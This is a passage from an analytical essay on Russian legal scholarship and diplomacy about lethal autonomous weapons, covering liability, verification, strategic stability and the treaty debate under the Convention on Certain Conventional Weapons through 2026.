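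Constant control is a stricter standard than control in whatever form a state prefers. In Lipova's summary, however, Plaksa does not call for new law. The same is true of N. A. Sinyaeva, who argued in 2020 that any removal of people from a decision to kill could be dangerous. She also feared that states with such weapons would use force more readily and attack more often. A supporter of the existing law could share both worries and answer that commanders must simply obey it.

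A. V. Ovcharov and A. V. Kozlov directly challenged the view that existing humanitarian law is enough. The title of their 2019 article states that the use of autonomous weapons requires regulation by criminal law, and they discussed criminalizing the weapons internationally. According to Lipova, they left open whether the operator or the manufacturer and developer should be liable. Ivanov and Korzhenyak treated this question as answerable under existing law.

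### Lipova's survey

Lipova claims in her abstract that experts agree existing law is inadequate, but the rest of her article does not support this. In her conclusion, she writes that most experts want to improve the law, while only "some researchers" think it is inadequate.

The Russian authors Lipova discusses do not supply the missing agreement. Nikolai Markotkin and Vasily Sychev wrote of "grey zones" in international law, Ovcharov and Kozlov raised the problem of liability, and B. Yu. Dereshko wanted an additional protocol. But Lipova also takes a list of threats from Kozyulin's 2018 article and omits his view that no gaps need immediate repair. She does not discuss Ivanov and Korzhenyak, though she may not have seen their article in time, since it appeared in a different journal only one issue earlier that year.

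Her more modest conclusion is better supported. Several Russian authors wanted clearer or additional rules, and some of them wrote for military lawyers rather than campaigners.

### The argument since 2021

Russia's legal argument has hardly changed since 2019. The Russian Federation (2024) told the other parties to the Convention that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons and "does not need to be adapted" to them. In a June paper on military artificial intelligence more broadly, the Russian Federation (2026) referred readers to its submission from the previous year for Russia's principles.

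Russian lawyers' discussion of liability has become more precise. In *"Beautiful future"?*, Evseev (2025), who teaches at the Russian State University of Justice in Moscow, examines how a court might hold someone responsible for a crime that an autonomous weapon commits. He rejects making the machine itself a legal person, partly because it has no guilty mind and no property from which to compensate victims.

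Evseev then considers whether the people who program or use the weapon could be criminally liable. A court could treat them as committing a crime through another, but this model implies that the weapon is a person. Several companies in different countries may also have written the software, and companies cannot be held liable under international criminal law. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a person can be criminally liable for a result they knew would follow in the ordinary course of events. Evseev thinks prosecutors could rarely prove that a manufacturer or operator had this knowledge.

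That leaves command responsibility, under which commanders answer for crimes by their forces that they failed to prevent. The German jurist Thomas Weigend, whom Evseev cites, doubts that machines count as "forces". Commanders may also be unable to foresee what a weapon will do if even its developers cannot. A commander would clearly be liable after seeing a weapon stray off course in testing and sending it into battle anyway. In many other cases nobody might be criminally liable, which is a serious problem for Ivanov and Korzhenyak's claim that the law can already identify the person responsible.

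Evseev concludes that people must keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons because a court could not otherwise attribute the weapons' acts to anyone. Russia rejects that phrase. He considers the expert group's guiding principles too general to bring the weapons under legal control. He accepts that Russia may take whatever position it likes, but thinks it should not encourage a "gap of impunity" by blocking every attempt at international control. Until states agree on something better, he would rely on the Martens Clause.

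Critics of Russia's position can now also cite evidence from the war in Ukraine. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, writes in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) that Russian forces use drones connected to their operators by fibre-optic cable. The operator keeps control in real time and can call off an attack, the sort of safeguard Russia recommends in Geneva, yet Russian forces have deliberately attacked civilians with these drones. Mako reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than the year before.

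These are not autonomous weapons under any definition that requires the machine to choose its target, so the figures are little evidence of how such a machine would behave. The figures also aren't evidence of a missing rule, since deliberate attacks on civilians are already war crimes. They are relevant, however, to Ivanov and Korzhenyak's view that the real issue is national enforcement and political will. They may be right, but they leave enforcement to the same governments whose forces carry out the attacks.

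## Whether a treaty is premature

Ivanov, Korzhenyak and Lapikhina hardly leave open the possibility that a treaty might be right later. They call any legally or even politically binding document "impractical and counterproductive", reject moratoriums, and think it too early to discuss even a code of conduct. Yet they also report that several of the states opposed to a total ban had adopted their own temporary moratoriums on creating fully autonomous weapons. If that is right, at least those governments found a pause practical.

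The arguments for delaying a treaty concern civilian technology, the difficulty of verification and the possible benefits of the weapons, as well as the lack of a definition and the claim that existing law is sufficient.

### Civilian robotics and the laser precedent

Software that recognises objects can guide a delivery robot or a missile. Ivanov and Korzhenyak doubt that states can clearly separate military from civilian uses, and they do not want a treaty to hold back information technology, artificial intelligence or peaceful robotics. In its September 2021 working paper, the Russian Federation added that attitudes towards technology may change as people gain experience with it. An early treaty could therefore set rules based on a fear that later experience would have removed.

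An international treaty can hinder civilian robotics, and Russia had civilian projects to protect. Markotkin and Chernenko describe some of them in the Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020). In March 2020, an industry partnership that included the internet company Yandex asked three ministries to suspend provisions of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic because they impeded driverless vehicles.

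But the road convention regulates civilian vehicles directly, while a weapons treaty could regulate only the use of force. Ivanov and Korzhenyak themselves list the Chemical Weapons Convention among the fundamental instruments in this field, and it bans chemical weapons without banning the chemical industry. The risk to civilian robotics calls for careful drafting but is a weak reason to delay a treaty.

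The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers was carefully drafted to be narrow, which left surgeons and manufacturers free to use lasers. Ivanov and Korzhenyak reject it as a precedent because of this narrow scope. States also adopted it before the weapon reached the battlefield, and they could do the same with a narrow protocol on autonomous weapons, such as one against those that target people.

### Secrecy and verification

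The secrecy that weakens Article 36 reviews would also make a ban hard to enforce. Ivanov and Korzhenyak add that identifying an autonomous weapon takes expertise and that a state could hide its use. Two identical-looking drones might differ only in a few lines of code that require an operator's approval, and an army could delete those lines after the inspectors left. This is a serious problem because a state that complied might lose a war to one that cheated.

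Nuclear arms control offers a partial answer. Alexei Arbatov, who headed IMEMO's Center for International Security, reviewed its history in *Вооружения и дипломатия* ("Arms and diplomacy"; Arbatov 2020). In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union began to put several warheads on one missile. Reconnaissance satellites could see the silos but could not count the warheads inside them, so arms control seemed doomed. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the two sides inspected the warheads on each other's missiles and exchanged data from missile tests. They also made a political commitment to cap their nuclear cruise missiles at sea at 880 each, with notifications but no verification. According to Arbatov, neither side ever broke this commitment.

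Software is harder to inspect than a warhead because an army can copy or replace it in minutes. But the cruise missile limit shows that rivals have sometimes accepted restrictions they could not check. Ivanov and Korzhenyak also rely on humanitarian law, although they concede that nobody verifies the weapons reviews it requires. If they accept unverified rules in humanitarian law, the lack of verification cannot by itself rule out a treaty. They could answer that a treaty would also require states to give up a military advantage, which makes cheating more tempting.

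### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

Russia argued in a 2019 working paper, and again in 2021, that autonomy reduces human error and accidental attacks on civilians. In Ivanov and Korzhenyak's summary, the weapons' possible tasks included guarding nuclear power stations, dams and bridges, clearing mines and eliminating terrorist groups. Russian scholars also cite the American roboticist Ron Arkin, who argued that machines do not suffer stress and that their sensors are often more accurate than human senses.

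Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* records another part of Russia's argument, that the person who plans an operation decides whether and how to use the weapon. This moves human error from firing the weapon to planning the operation. A planner who is wrong about where civilians are can still send an accurate weapon to the wrong place.

Supervision may not catch the machine's own mistakes either. Lipova reports Noel Sharkey's view that operators mostly accept a computer's recommendations because they are short of time, and that they overlook ambiguous messages and suppress their doubts. A software fault can also recur in every weapon that runs the software, whereas a tired soldier's mistake usually affects one engagement. A chapter published by the PIR Center quotes a warning that accidents with fully autonomous weapons, likened to Chernobyl and Bhopal, "cannot be ruled out". A lower average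 error rate would not show that these weapons were safer if their rare failures were much worse.

A. Yu. Skuratova and E. E. Korolkova wrote in 2019 that a machine's lack of emotion has both an advantage and a drawback, since a machine does not panic or take revenge but also does not feel pity. Kozyulin mentions the critics' point that sympathy often restrains people from using weapons. Russia's paper, by contrast, listed an operator's moral attitudes among the possible sources of harm. Those attitudes can cause harm if the operator hates the people in front of him, but they can also lead him to refuse an unlawful order.

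If no autonomous weapons exist, as Russia holds, their promised benefits and feared harms cannot be measured and are equally speculative. Nadibaidze (2022), a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, points out that Russia often illustrated the benefits with existing systems, which it otherwise wanted to keep out of the discussion.

People who agree that the evidence on autonomous weapons is thin can still disagree about whether to delay a ban or the weapons themselves. Lipova cites the American law professor Michael Schmitt, who thought it illogical to ban a weapon still in development and premature to say that it would do more harm than weapons under human control. She also cites Christof Heyns, who as a UN special rapporteur called in 2013 for a moratorium on developing such weapons, to give states time to answer the open questions. Russia opposes both a treaty and a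 moratorium, so its approach lets armies keep developing the weapons while evidence is gathered.

### Kozyulin's three groups of threats

In his 2018 article, Kozyulin sorted the dangers of autonomous weapons and military artificial intelligence into three groups. His concerns went well beyond mistakes on the battlefield.

One danger of autonomous weapons is the loss of human control over the use of force, with the legal and moral problems that the expert group discussed. Another is damage to strategic stability, which a joint Soviet-American declaration of 1990 defined as a relationship in which neither power has an incentive to strike first. The declaration distinguished crisis stability from arms race stability, in which neither side has a reason to build up its forces. Kozyulin thought military artificial intelligence could upset both. Kozyulin's 2019 report for the PIR Center gives the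 example of autonomous craft that might one day find and follow submarines carrying nuclear missiles. A country that relied on those submarines to retaliate could no longer be sure they would survive an attack, and might be tempted to fire first.

The remaining group concerns time. Computers collect and analyse information faster than people can, so each side has to decide faster to keep up with the other. Kozyulin feared that commanders would end up with "just one button to press", approving what the machine had already worked out. He wrote in 2019 that humans would eventually slow the process down, and armies would hand the decision to machines as well. He saw an early sign of this in an American proposal for an automatic nuclear launch system like the Soviet-era Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand.

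Arbatov was less alarmed about some of the technology. He cited calculations by a Russian Defence Ministry institute showing that a 95% chance of destroying one missile silo would require 14 conventional cruise missiles accurate to within five metres, or 35 accurate to within eight. He concluded that experts greatly exaggerate the threat that precise conventional weapons pose to the nuclear balance. This answers the claim that such weapons could disarm a nuclear power in a surprise attack, but not Kozyulin's worry about submarines or about time.

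Kozyulin also explained in his 2019 report why he expected an arms race. He described a "technological dictate", in which armies more or less have to adopt new technologies because a country that falls behind may never catch up. Russia could not afford such a race. Its military budget was about $48 billion, while the United States spent almost $90 billion on military research and development alone. But Kozyulin thought circumstances might force Russia to take part anyway. He did not believe anyone could win, because no country was likely to regain the position the United States held in 1945 as the only nuclear power, and weaker states would look for cheap and destructive ways to hit back.

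He found no forum able to stop this. The existing ones were suitable only for small steps, and the talks under the Convention dealt only with human control. He also saw no country leading the effort. He thought the United States could have led but probably would not, and he wondered whether Europe might. As a precedent he cited Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, who called for an end to nuclear tests in 1954, when India had no nuclear weapons and only moral authority. Nine years later, states agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

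Moscow could use parts of this analysis. If the Geneva talks covered only one of the three groups of threats, a treaty would do little to limit the arms race. A poorer country also has reason to fear a ban that richer rivals might evade. Kozyulin's choice of examples suits Moscow too, since none of the weapons programmes he names in the 2018 article is Russian. Yet Putin had announced Poseidon, an unmanned underwater vehicle able to carry nuclear weapons, in March of that year.

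On timing, however, his argument undercuts the official position that states should wait for working samples. If advances in technology keep pushing armies to adopt these weapons, waiting makes an agreement harder to reach, because more states will have bought them and built their plans around them. He ended the 2018 article by saying that the right course was to prevent the worst case in advance. His case is weaker because he says little about what an agreement would contain. Nehru's proposal concerned nuclear explosions, which other countries can detect, while a change in software is much easier to hide.

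### IMEMO and the proposal for a protocol

The arms-control specialists at IMEMO wrote about limiting weapons in general and said much less about the expert group. In an article about nuclear arms, Arbatov mainly argued against a group of Russian and foreign experts who believed that new technology had made traditional treaties obsolete. He argued that most of the supposedly new weapons had been in development for decades, and that negotiators had brought bigger technical changes under control before. He thought the obstacle was political, since governments had gone years without serious negotiations and should not be surprised that new weapons escaped control.

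Arbatov's examples are mostly agreements between two nuclear powers that each wanted something from the other. The expert group had no such bargain to offer and needed every delegation's consent. Still, Arbatov attributed the problem to governments no longer trying to reach agreements, rather than to technology driving their decisions, as Kozyulin did.

Yevtodyeva and Oznobishchev, in *Military Unmanned Systems*, studied unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels, many of which are not autonomous weapons. They expected the world market to grow and become a major obstacle to limiting such systems. They also doubted that export controls would get stronger, because manufacturers adjust their products to fit categories with looser rules, know-how crosses borders without physical shipment, and some of the largest exporters do not follow the existing arrangements. The abstract does not mention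 the expert group, but the forecast bears on its work. If growing sales make control harder, states that wait for the technology to mature before negotiating a treaty will face more producers who stand to lose from one. IMEMO's Konstantin Bogdanov and Yevtodyeva wrote directly about lethal autonomous weapons in a 2022 article, after the main debate.

B. Yu. Dereshko proposed an additional protocol to the Convention in 2018. Ivanov and Korzhenyak explain that a party to the Convention must accept at least two of its protocols but need not accept them all. Russia could therefore have let other states adopt a protocol and avoided unwanted obligations by declining to join it. Instead, it opposed negotiations altogether, which also prevented the other parties from binding themselves under the Convention.

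### Why Russia opposed a treaty

Russia's stated arguments may not be its real motives. A common explanation is that Russia wants to develop these weapons without restrictions to gain a military advantage. Ivanov and Korzhenyak lend this some support by observing that the countries against a total ban, including Russia, the United States, Israel and South Korea, are those that invest heavily in the research. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Russia is moving step by step towards autonomous decision-making, especially at the front. This is stronger evidence of what Russia wants now than of what its diplomats wanted in 2017, before the full-scale war in Ukraine.

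Markotkin and Chernenko put more weight on industry. They write that Russia's stance on a ban "proceeds from efforts to lobby the interests of the domestic defense industry", as in most countries that make unmanned vehicles. They list companies with something at stake, such as Kalashnikov and other subsidiaries of the state corporation Rostec. But they do not describe any company pressuring the Foreign Ministry, and the lobbying they document is for driverless cars and rules on data. Since the state owns Rostec, the industry's interests are also hard to separate from the government's.

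Nadibaidze accepts that such interests matter but thinks they don't fully explain Russia's position. If Russia knew it was behind the United States and China, she argues, it should have supported some regulation to slow them down. To find out what else guided its position, she collected Russia's written submissions and listened to recordings of its statements at meetings under the Convention from 2014 to March 2022. She interpreted them in light of Russian leaders' view of their country as a great power entitled to an equal say in a world with several centres of power.

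Nadibaidze found this self-image in Russia's repeated warnings about "politicised" definitions and in its insistence that each state choose its own form of human control. Russia had once accepted that the idea of meaningful human control might be useful to the talks, but by 2019 it called such concepts purely subjective and warned that they could serve narrow national interests. Nadibaidze does not claim to have proved that identity caused the policy, and her method could not show that, since diplomats who wanted to protect a weapons programme might use the same language about sovereignty.

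Her objection to the military explanation depends on Russia seeing itself as behind. Markotkin and Chernenko agree that it was not a global leader, but say that it viewed itself as one of the leaders in artificial intelligence and robotics. A country that believed this would have little reason to want limits. Even one that knew it was behind might oppose a treaty if it expected its rivals to cheat or hoped to catch up.

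Russia's view of itself as a great power seems to explain its choice of forum better than its opposition to rules. A country that wants an equal say with the strongest powers has good reason to prefer a body in which it can block decisions. But a great power can also sign treaties, and the nuclear agreements with Washington confirmed Moscow's equal status. Military and industrial interests explain more simply why Russia opposed even a non-binding code of conduct.

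### The treaty debate after 2021

The dispute over the forum intensified after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Nadibaidze, the Russian delegation said at the expert group's March 2022 session that European Union restrictions had put it in a "discriminatory position". It stalled the talks by opposing a formal format for most of the session.

Supporters of a treaty increasingly turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and where Russia has no veto. Russia voted against the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but still sent its views to the Secretary-General. In its 2024 submission, Russia listed ways of exercising human control, including testing, the ability to switch the weapon off, and the limits on targets, duration and area that it had accepted in 2021.

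The Lieber Institute reports that in October 2025 Russia again told the General Assembly's First Committee that moving the discussion elsewhere would be "counterproductive". States had scheduled the Convention's Seventh Review Conference for November 2026. As long as the subject stayed under the Convention, a mandate to negotiate a treaty would need Russia's consent.

Russian authors meanwhile moved in different directions. In 2018 Kozyulin advised preventing the worst case in advance, but by April 2026 he considered a ban impossible. This differs from calling a ban premature, which implies that one might be possible later. His two positions are far apart but not necessarily contradictory, since a person can think a ban desirable without expecting one.

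In July 2026 the *Moscow Journal of International Law*, which had published Ivanov and Korzhenyak's article, carried a call for a new treaty, *International Legal Regulation of Illegal Trafficking of Military Robots*. In it, Begishev (2026), a professor of criminal law in Kazan, and the postgraduate student Denis Kiiko argue that humanitarian law, the Convention and export controls are all failing to stop a black market in military robots. They want a multilateral treaty with clear prohibitions, common terminology and effective verification, mainly because they fear that terrorists and organised criminals will obtain the robots. Their proposal therefore builds on the 2021 article, which also recommended mandatory international rules to keep weapons from terrorists.

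A treaty against trafficking could leave Russia's own army free to use autonomous weapons, so it does not directly contradict the official position. But it would need a definition and a system of verification, and Ivanov and Korzhenyak had given the lack of both as reasons to hold back. Begishev and Kiiko treat the lack of a common definition as a gap the treaty itself should fill.
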